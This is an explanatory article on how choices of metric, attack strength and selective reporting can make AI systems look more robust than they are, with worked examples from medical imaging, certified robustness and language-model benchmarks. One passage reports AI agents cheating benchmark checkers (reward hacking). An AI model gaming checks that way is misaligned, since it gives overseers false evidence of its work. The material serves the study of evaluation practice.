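# Robustness hacking: how metrics and benchmarks can make AI systems look more robust than they are

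## What a robustness score is and how it can be gamed

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change, or when someone attacks it. It matters because a system learns from one collection of data and then works on another. An image classifier trained on sharp daylight photographs will also have to handle fog, cheap cameras and sometimes people who try to make it fail. Developers usually report robustness as a number, most often an accuracy score under changed conditions. The developer often also chooses which kind of accuracy counts, what changes and by how much, and which results to publish. Robustness hacking is using these choices to raise the score without making the system more robust.

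### A mammography system meets a new scanner

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The system scores each case and recommends calling the woman back for further examination if the score passes a threshold. On past images from the UK's National Health Service, it flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one from the same manufacturer. The researchers attribute the rise to a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on.

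The team then ran the system at twelve London screening sites without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images that were several years old. At one screening service, the system flagged 11.3% of women, while the first human reader called back 3.8%. At the other, the system flagged 12.3%, compared with the first reader's 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

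The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) hardly changed over the same period. AUC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and it was 0.98 both on the old data and in live use. It depends only on how the system ranks cases, so a badly placed threshold does not affect it. The system ranked cases about as well after the move as before, but the decisions it would have given a clinic were worse, at least until someone reset the threshold. The scanner was probably not the only cause, since the mix of women and the habits of the human readers had changed too. Kelly and colleagues published both results. A vendor could have published only the AUC without saying anything false, and a hospital reading it would have expected no trouble.

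### Robustness of what, and to what

"Robust" is therefore an incomplete description on its own. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, divides the concept into four parts: a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target has to stay stable when the modifier changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount of instability the user can accept. For the mammography system, the target might be the share of healthy women it does not flag, the modifier the scanner, the domain the scanner models in British clinics, and the tolerance one or two percentage points.

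*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) builds on this account and reduces it to two questions a tester can use. The first is which kind of performance must hold up ("robustness of what"). Common measures include accuracy, precision (the share of the system's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds), and they are not interchangeable. A video filter for children should favour precision in the videos it lets through, because losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shoplifting detector may favour recall and accept false alarms. The second question is which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answer has to be more specific than "different inputs", because a model can cope with many kinds of chest X-ray and fail completely on anything else. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust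 but doesn't answer either question.

Changes can be natural or adversarial. Natural changes, such as new equipment, noise or bad light, arise without anyone intending harm. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during development but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand, because clinics took them in poor light. Adversarial changes are deliberate. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a coloured patch that disabled the motion-sensing component of self-driving cars when placed in a scene.

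Natural change and deliberate attack call for different tests. For natural change, a tester can collect a sample of the new conditions and average the results, but an attacker looks for the one input that works. A good result on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) extend this point to every type of change in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Passing a test with blurred images, for example, does not establish robustness to fog.

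### Comparing two accuracy scores

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, unchanged test data. Perturbed accuracy is accuracy on a fixed test set that has altered inputs or comes from a different source, such as a second hospital. Two common scores for robustness to natural change are the difference between these accuracies and perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. If a classifier gets 95% right on images from the old scanner and 90% on images from the new one, it has lost five percentage points, or kept about 95% of its accuracy.

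A score of this type depends on the accuracy metric used to compute it, and the subtraction doesn't correct for a badly chosen one. The same model, tested on the same two sets of images, can look stable under one metric and unstable under another, as the mammography system did under AUC and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears).

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" to every picture could score about as well. Such a program would also pass a robustness test based on plain accuracy. Its answer doesn't depend on the picture, so changing the camera would not lower its accuracy as long as melanoma stays equally rare.

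Low initial accuracy can also make a system look more robust than it is, because its accuracy has little room to fall. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) notes this for gpt-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The model answered only 3.8% correctly to begin with, so the small change in its accuracy afterwards may reflect that low starting point more than robustness.

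Their main finding is that the subtraction also lets gains on some questions cancel losses on others. They placed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless letter strings in front of benchmark questions and asked eight language models each question many times, with and without the padding. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the overall accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning changed by 0.1 percentage points. But on the tenth of questions where the padding hurt most, its rate of correct answers fell by an average of 21.4 points, after a correction for random variation between samples, and gains on other questions hid this drop.

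Random letters are an artificial disturbance, and using more computation at answering time partly reduced the effect. But in any test of this kind, newly correct answers can offset new errors in the score. If a new system misreads a scan that the old one read correctly, and correctly reads another patient's scan that the old one misread, the score stays the same but the first patient is worse off.

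### Accuracy under attack

For deliberate attacks the usual measure is robust accuracy: the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly under every allowed change. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and D for a measure of the distance between two inputs. An input counts as robustly correct only if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. A common budget for small photographs is 8/255. It lets an attacker shift each colour value of each pixel by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

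Robust accuracy is a much harder standard than perturbed accuracy because the classifier must be right under every allowed alteration of an image. Suppose three different alterations each fool the classifier on ten out of 100 images. Perturbed accuracy is 90% for each alteration. If the three sets of ten do not overlap, the classifier gets only 70 images right under all three, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than 70%. With a real budget, the number of possible alterations is astronomically large.

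The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either untestable or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, since they can swap the picture for another. The paper also follows an old rule from cryptography that the designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and may keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key.

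They acknowledge that budgets such as 8/255 match few real threats, but defend using them because a system that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. Passing the narrow test does not show that a system would pass the broader ones.

A related figure is the attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines in the usual way for classifiers, as the fraction of initially correct answers that an attack overturns. Robust accuracy is instead a fraction of the whole test set. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack overturns 36 of those 90. The attack success rate is 36/90, or 40%, and the measured robust accuracy is 54/100, or 54%. Robust accuracy is lower than 60% because it also counts the ten images that were wrong from the start.

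### Why a failed attack proves little

Testers can't try every allowed change to an image, so they run an attack, a program that searches for a change the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search wasn't good enough to find it. Measured robust accuracy therefore either matches the true figure or overstates it, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

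Carlini and colleagues call robustness to attack a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Random testing is of little help. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

Formal verification aims to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. *Veriphi* (2026), a verification method for neural networks, combines such proofs with attacks. It first runs quick attacks and marks the input as not robust if any succeeds. It starts the slower proof only if they all fail. For this proof, it computes the lowest score that any allowed change could produce for the true class and the highest for every other class, and it certifies the input if the true class's lowest score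 is still above the others' highest scores.

Unlike attacks, proofs tend to underestimate robustness. The computed ranges are often wider than the real ones, which leads the verifier to reject safe inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that the share of inputs certified depends on the verifier as well as the model, and can drop just because the developer trained the model with one method of calculation and tested it with another. True robust accuracy lies between the share that a sound verifier can certify and the share that survives the attacks. If a developer reports only the upper figure, readers cannot tell how wide the gap is.

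*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) examined six supposedly robust image classifiers from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the claims about their robustness might be unreliable.

Even an exact robust accuracy would hide differences between inputs, because it is an average over them. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of a classifier's training images, choosing images close to the line between two classes, and then looked for small changes that would bring back the original label. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the inputs that the classifier had got right. With the same budget, their search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the classifier had learned. Planted errors are not typical inputs, so the second figure doesn't predict how often the classifier would fail in use, but it shows that a defence can protect some inputs much less than its average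 suggests.

### Robustness hacking

Robustness hacking means choosing or optimising how robustness is measured in a way that raises the score without a matching gain in robustness, whether deliberately or not. The phrase is not an established technical term, and it is unclear who coined it. The best-studied related practice is fairness hacking, the selective reporting of fairness tests. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) models the concept on p-hacking in statistics and describes the practice as malicious.

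Robustness hacking can be unintentional. A researcher who has spent months on a defence, tries the standard attacks with their default settings and sees them fail will be inclined to believe the result. Carlini and colleagues warn against this kind of self-deception, and point out that those attacks and settings were developed against older defences and may work badly against a new one. If they do, the resulting score is as inflated as a deliberately rigged one. Intent affects how much blame the researcher deserves, but a hospital that relies on the score faces the same risk either way.

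In robustness hacking, the flaw in a test comes from people's decisions about what to measure and report, and the system being tested may be entirely passive. Most robustness hacking doesn't involve breaking into a computer. It also differs from reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to collect its reward, or to pass an automatic check, without doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat the checker in 323 of them. The distinction between robustness hacking and reward hacking blurs when developers train a system towards a particular robustness score, because the training process can then find the test's flaw for them.

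Owotogbe and colleagues observe that robustness evaluations differ in their attacks, the severity of the changes, the datasets, the metrics and the pass marks, which makes results hard to compare. For the purpose of gaming a score, six choices matter most:

1. The accuracy metric: which kind of correct performance has to survive the change.
2. The formula: how the raw results become one number, whether through a difference, a ratio or an average over distances.
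3. The attacks: how strong they are, and whether their designer knew the defence.
4. The test conditions: which changes the test includes, how severe they are, and whether the system has already practised on them.
5. The selection of runs: how many evaluations the developer carried out, and which of them readers get to see.
6. The integrity of the test: whether the test data are sound, and whether the system that the auditor examines is the one that people will use.

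## How the choice of accuracy metric changes the robustness score

The choice of accuracy metric or robustness formula can make a fragile system look robust. A badly chosen metric can also make a robust system look fragile, so changing the metric is not necessarily gaming.

### One screening test under five metrics

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have. On clean data it finds 45 of the 50 and raises 45 false alarms. On perturbed data, such as images of the same people from a cheaper scanner, it finds 15 and raises 15 false alarms.

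Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the same on clean and perturbed data. The model makes 50 mistakes on each, but the number of ill people it misses rises from 5 on clean data to 35 on perturbed data, while the number of healthy people it wrongly flags falls from 45 to 15.

Recall, the share of ill people found, and precision, the share of alarms that are right, treat the two kinds of mistake separately. Two more metrics build on them:

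- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It lies closer to the lower of the two values, so high precision can't fully make up for poor recall.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the matching figure for healthy people. It gives the 50 ill people as much weight as the 950 healthy ones.

| Metric | Clean data | Perturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
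| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.64 |

A developer who picks the metric after seeing these results can report a loss anywhere from zero to 60 percentage points. Choosing specificity would even show a gain, from 95.3% to 98.4%.

The model now flags fewer people, both ill and healthy. This can happen when a change in the images lowers all the model's risk scores but the alarm threshold stays the same. Accuracy does not reflect the damage because it counts a false alarm and a missed illness as equally bad, and having 30 fewer false alarms exactly offsets the 30 extra missed illnesses.

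Reporting recall alone would not solve the problem, because a model that flags everyone has a recall of 100% on any data. If the perturbation raises the risk scores, as the newer scanner probably did for the mammography system, recall can hold steady while false alarms increase sharply. Balanced accuracy can also hide false alarms. It is 0.93 on the clean data even though half the alarms are false. A sensible choice for a screening programme would be recall together with a limit on false alarms, fixed before the perturbed test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 of the Act does not clarify what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness.

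### Drop, retention and perturbed accuracy

After choosing an accuracy metric, the developer can report the drop from clean to perturbed accuracy, the share of clean accuracy retained, or perturbed accuracy alone. These scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. The table compares two models and a program that always gives the same answer, on a test with two equally common classes.

| System | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Share retained |
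|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 90% |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 100% |

Model B's accuracy drops less than model A's, and it retains a larger share of its clean accuracy. But model A gets 22 more cases right in every 100 on perturbed data, so it is the better choice for use under those conditions. The drop is still useful to a buyer who has seen only the clean accuracy, since it measures how much that figure overstates accuracy on perturbed data.

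A program that gives the same answer to every input has the best possible accuracy drop and retention, but it is useless, like one that answers "no melanoma" to every picture. Average certified radius, a score based on proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer, has a related weakness.

Consistency scores, which measure how often a system repeats its answer when a tester rewords the question, share this flaw. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which presents a method for training language models to answer reworded prompts alike, warns that high agreement may come from a collapsed model that predicts one label for everything, and therefore also reports F1. A model can also be consistently wrong without collapsing. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that language models gave consistent but wrong answers to about 4% to 5% of questions from financial analysts' exams,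 depending on the exam level. In 77.7% of these cases, the wrong answer was the same for all three altered versions of the question, so a majority vote would not have corrected it.

### Measuring robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

More accurate models tend to do better on perturbed data too, which makes it hard to tell whether a new technique has added any robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. Under a distribution shift, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second still classifies slightly more images correctly after the shift, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

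Their solution was a score called effective robustness:

effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Here β(x) is the perturbed accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. It comes from a line fitted to the clean and perturbed accuracies of 78 standard image classifiers, after converting each accuracy x to ln(x/(1 − x)), which makes the relationship nearly linear. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually have 68% perturbed accuracy, a model with the same clean accuracy but 71% perturbed accuracy has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

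They tested 204 classifiers. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the best of these models were only one or two points above the line on the newly collected datasets, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. If a technique lowers both clean and perturbed accuracy, the lower clean accuracy also lowers the predicted perturbed accuracy. The score improves if this prediction falls further than the actual perturbed accuracy. This happened in a test on neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction, but among those built on one common design, the training had lowered perturbed accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and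 colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the perturbed accuracy with the technique minus the perturbed accuracy without it. They consider a technique useful only if both measures are positive.

The prediction also depends on which test supplies the clean accuracy. This mattered for CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images and can then classify photographs without further training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes CLIP as the first method to achieve substantial effective robustness consistently across several shifts. The comparison measured clean accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although CLIP had not trained on it.

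*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of comparison with two clean tests. With ImageNet as the clean test, models trained on captioned images looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet. The ranking reversed when the clean test came from the captioned images. A model does worse on a clean test that doesn't resemble its training data, so the formula predicts a low perturbed accuracy, which the model easily beats.

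Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting perturbed accuracy from both clean tests at once. Models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference, and zero with both references. The new prediction also fitted much better, explaining 98% of the variation between models on one set of shifted images, compared with 22% before.

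CLIP is highly accurate on unfamiliar images, but this result undermines the claim that it is more accurate on them than its performance on familiar images would predict. Some models kept part of their lead, including a group of fine-tuned models whose lead still averaged 4.68 points, and Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion about these. Their correction also requires knowing what data every model was trained on, which outsiders can't check when a developer keeps that data private.

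### Averages that hide weak groups

Every score so far is an average over a test set, so the largest group in the set counts the most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients come from one group and 100 from another, and a model is right for 95% of each. A new scanner leaves accuracy unchanged for the large group but lowers it to 65% for the small one. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, which looks harmless even though the model is now wrong for more than a third of the small group.

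The accuracy of real systems can differ this much between groups even before anyone perturbs the data. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared programs that detect fake news on Chinese social media. One averaged 88.65% accuracy, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science. Two others had almost identical averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their weakest topics were 86.96% and 89.66%. The program with the better weakest topic was the paper's own, so emphasizing that figure is also a choice of metric that favors it. The figure is still useful, because a user who mostly reads science news gains little from good results on military news.

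Averaging over kinds of perturbation causes the same problem. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, changed multiple-choice questions in seven ways and measured how often four families of language models gave their most common answer. Consistency was 0.913 for rephrased instructions and 0.407 for reordered options. The average over all seven kinds of change was about 0.82, which describes neither case well.

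The low figure for option order may be partly a result of how the answers were scored. If option B moves to position C, a consistent model that chose B should now answer C, so the scorer has to translate letters back into options. Kamal and colleagues describe this translation for relabelled options but are less explicit about reordered ones.

### When the metric makes a model look fragile

Researchers disagree about how much of prompt sensitivity, the tendency of language models to perform differently when the same task is worded differently, is this kind of artefact. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring produced much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work.

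They tested seven language models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were small and open, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three benchmarks were multiple-choice and three had free-form answers. The templates varied the instruction's wording, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question itself.

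Hua and colleagues then scored the results in two ways, with a rigid method and with a language-model judge. For the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method counted the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, without using the model's written reply. This can go wrong when a template leads the model to start its reply with other words. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the rigid method counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" earned only half the credit when the reference answer was "50 years". The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

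The difference was largest for Gemma-2, one of the open models, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The standard deviation was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge.

The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. On ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template still affected which models ranked higher.

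Several checks support this explanation. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Two older models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the improvement did not come from newer models being more stable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent formulas, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.959 and 0.965). The instability therefore came from crude scoring, which carefully written rules could avoid too.

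Three students also marked 600 answers from each benchmark by hand. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall, though less well on NarrativeQA. This agreement makes it unlikely that the judge was simply marking wrong answers as correct. Replacing the original metric raised the score because that metric had understated the models' robustness.

### The sensitivity that remains

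The students' marks also show a limit to the finding. For 73% of the questions, the model's answers across the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong, a share that Hua and colleagues consider high and see as support for their finding. But for the other 27%, the choice of template could decide whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of 48% of the questions.

Benchmark accuracy can stay almost constant in spite of this because gains and losses cancel, as they did when Zhang and colleagues put random letters in front of questions. To prevent the cancelling, they also calculated an instability score. For each question they took the change in the model's rate of correct answers, ignored whether it was a gain or a loss, and averaged the results:

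instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on the GPQA questions fell by 3.0 points, but its instability was 11.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 53.2 points. A language model graded these answers, so the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise does not explain the changes.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a similar pattern with ordinary rewording. They gave 13 models free-form questions and paraphrases of them, using two automatic filters to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Overall accuracy usually moved by less than five points. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between the original questions and the majority verdict across all wordings. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, the majority verdict differed from the verdict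 on the original wording. Some of those differences are switches between a wrong answer and a refusal, which matter less than a lost correct answer. The filters were also imperfect, as human checkers confirmed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases asked the same thing.

Faghih and colleagues suggest reporting the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording tested. This resembles robust accuracy but covers only those wordings. This share was lower than ordinary accuracy for every model they tested.

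Changing the template barely moves the average, partly because different templates suit different questions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that examined four models, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the combination of template and example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

In tests that changed the question itself, even average accuracy changed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation and other disturbances to common benchmarks. For each model they recorded the largest drop that any disturbance of a given type caused, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to individual words lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered their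 scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. A single disturbance changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that replacing words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. The ranking of models on MMLU hardly changed.

These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who changed the instructions around a question but never misspelled the question itself. Romanou and colleagues told the models to reply with an answer letter, so format errors may account for some of the drops they found. On the evidence so far, reworded instructions have little effect on a modern model's average score under fair scoring, but they still change many individual answers. Typos can lower the average. The problem is probably shrinking, because Faghih and colleagues found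 that larger models were steadier, and gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning.

### What a lenient judge can hide

A language-model judge may also be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, respond to Hua and colleagues by testing this. They gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, and subtracted the disagreement found when a judge received identical instructions twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when the judge rated a summary from one to five. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges two equivalent instructions for comparing pairs of answers. One judge chose the same answer under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and another on seven. Checking a reply against a known correct answer is easier than rating or comparing,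 so these results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues.

Leniency is a different risk, because it can shrink a drop even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction p of all wrong answers. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is a + p(1 − a), and the measured drop is

(1 − p) × (true clean accuracy − true perturbed accuracy).

If the judge accepted half of a model's wrong answers, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 70% would appear as a fall from 95% to 85%, a drop of 10 points instead of 20. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an earlier study of thirteen judges, which found that they tended to be lenient.

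A judge can also miss a failure while following its instructions correctly. Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example where checking only the final answer would not be enough. A prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed data format, with fields named "answer" and "explanation". When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but used different field names. When the sentence structure was changed, it wrongly diagnosed pulmonary oedema.

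A judge of this kind would reject the wrong diagnosis and accept the right one despite its field names. That is fair if a doctor reads the reply, but hospital software that looks for a field named "answer" would find nothing, and the rigid scorer would have been correct to record a failure. The explanation also referred to the patient's "known history of COPD", which the original case description does not mention, so it could mislead a doctor who relied on it even though the diagnosis was right.

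## Average certified radius, a robustness metric that a useless classifier can win

Robustness scores can be misleading even when they are based on proofs, which look harder to game than tests. The developer has to combine thousands of proofs, one for each test input, into a single score. For a popular proof method called randomized smoothing, that score has often been the average certified radius (ACR). A classifier that gives every input the same answer can have a higher ACR than a much better classifier.

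### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Randomized smoothing takes an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and lets it vote on many noisy copies of each input. The majority answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Make a small batch of copies of the image, adding random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Note which class the base classifier names most often.
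2. Make a much larger batch of N new copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and count how many the base classifier puts in that class.
3. From this count, calculate a cautious lower estimate of p_A, the probability that the base classifier names that class on a noisy copy. The estimate is too high with a probability of at most α, which testers often set at 0.001.
4. If the estimate is above 0.5, insert it into the formula for the certified radius:

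R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2.3 for 0.99. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This is because moving an image by a distance d lowers σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which starts at R, by at most d, and the answer cannot change until this quantity reaches zero, where p_A is 0.5.

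With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, a change of this size spread evenly would shift each colour value by about three steps out of 255.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE*, from published timings, that certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, so testers have a good reason to vary N. Like a consistency score, the radius does not depend on whether the answer is right.

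### Averaging the radii

ACR brings correctness back in by counting every wrong answer as a radius of zero. For T test inputs,

ACR = (R₁c₁ + R₂c₂ + … + R_Tc_T) / T,

where c is 1 if the smoothed classifier's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If three images have radii of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 but the classifier gets the third one wrong, its ACR is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

The main alternative is certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so higher certified accuracy at large radii can make up for lower certified accuracy at small ones.

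### A constant answer can reach any score

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) states in Theorem 1 that a classifier that always predicts the same class can achieve an average certified radius (ACR) above any given value if the tester uses enough noisy copies of each input.

The proof is short. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always names the most common one. At least 1/K of the inputs belong to that class, so it gets at least that share right. On each of these inputs all N votes agree, and the lower estimate of p_A after N unanimous votes is α^(1/N). A classifier with a smaller p_A would have had less than an α chance of producing such a result. It follows that

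ACR ≥ (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1, so Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) grows without limit. To exceed a target average certified radius M, the tester needs N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.

The required N rises very quickly with the target ACR. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier needs 301 noisy copies per input to exceed an ACR of 1, about 218,000 to exceed 2, and about seven billion to exceed 3. At the usual N of 100,000, no input can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ. On a test with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would then have an ACR of only 0.38σ, well below that of a properly trained model. Raising σ increases its ACR without requiring more copies. Noise doesn't change the output of a classifier that ignores its input, so doubling σ doubles its ACR. Comparing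 models only at the same σ prevents this.

With few classes, the constant classifier can get a higher average certified radius than an accurate classifier at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, again with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. That classifier gets every input right, while the constant one gets half of them wrong.

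| Noisy copies per input (N) | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Changing only N changes the winner twice. A developer who picked N after seeing these results could make either classifier look more robust. The constant classifier leads whenever N is above 200 copies. The other classifier's ACR can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's reaches about 1.9 at 100,000 copies.

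N and σ can also determine the radii of a working system. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language models that detect attacks on computer networks, using 200 noisy copies per input. On one dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. These are the largest radii that 200 unanimous votes allow when α is 0.001. The system had 100% certified accuracy at both radii tested, but its median radius rose fourfold only because σ did.

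### Why easy inputs dominate the average

Sun and colleagues' second objection applies even when everyone uses the same N, α and σ. The certified radius grows slowly while p_A is moderate and very steeply as p_A approaches 1. At σ = 1 and N = 100,000, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by 0.7, from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 also increases the radius by 0.7, from 0 to 0.7.

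In the first case, the base classifier makes nine fewer mistakes per thousand noisy copies of an image that it already recognised almost every time. In the second, it gets 760 more copies per thousand right, and the smoothed classifier's answer changes from wrong to right. ACR counts the two improvements equally. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to ACR, because the radius is zero when p_A is below 0.5.

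A larger radius still offers real protection, and raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 may be difficult, but the value of the larger radius depends on the attacker. If an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, extending its radius from 2.3 to 3.0 adds no protection, yet ACR counts the full increase. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but consistently fails to learn some difficult faces.

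### How research followed the metric

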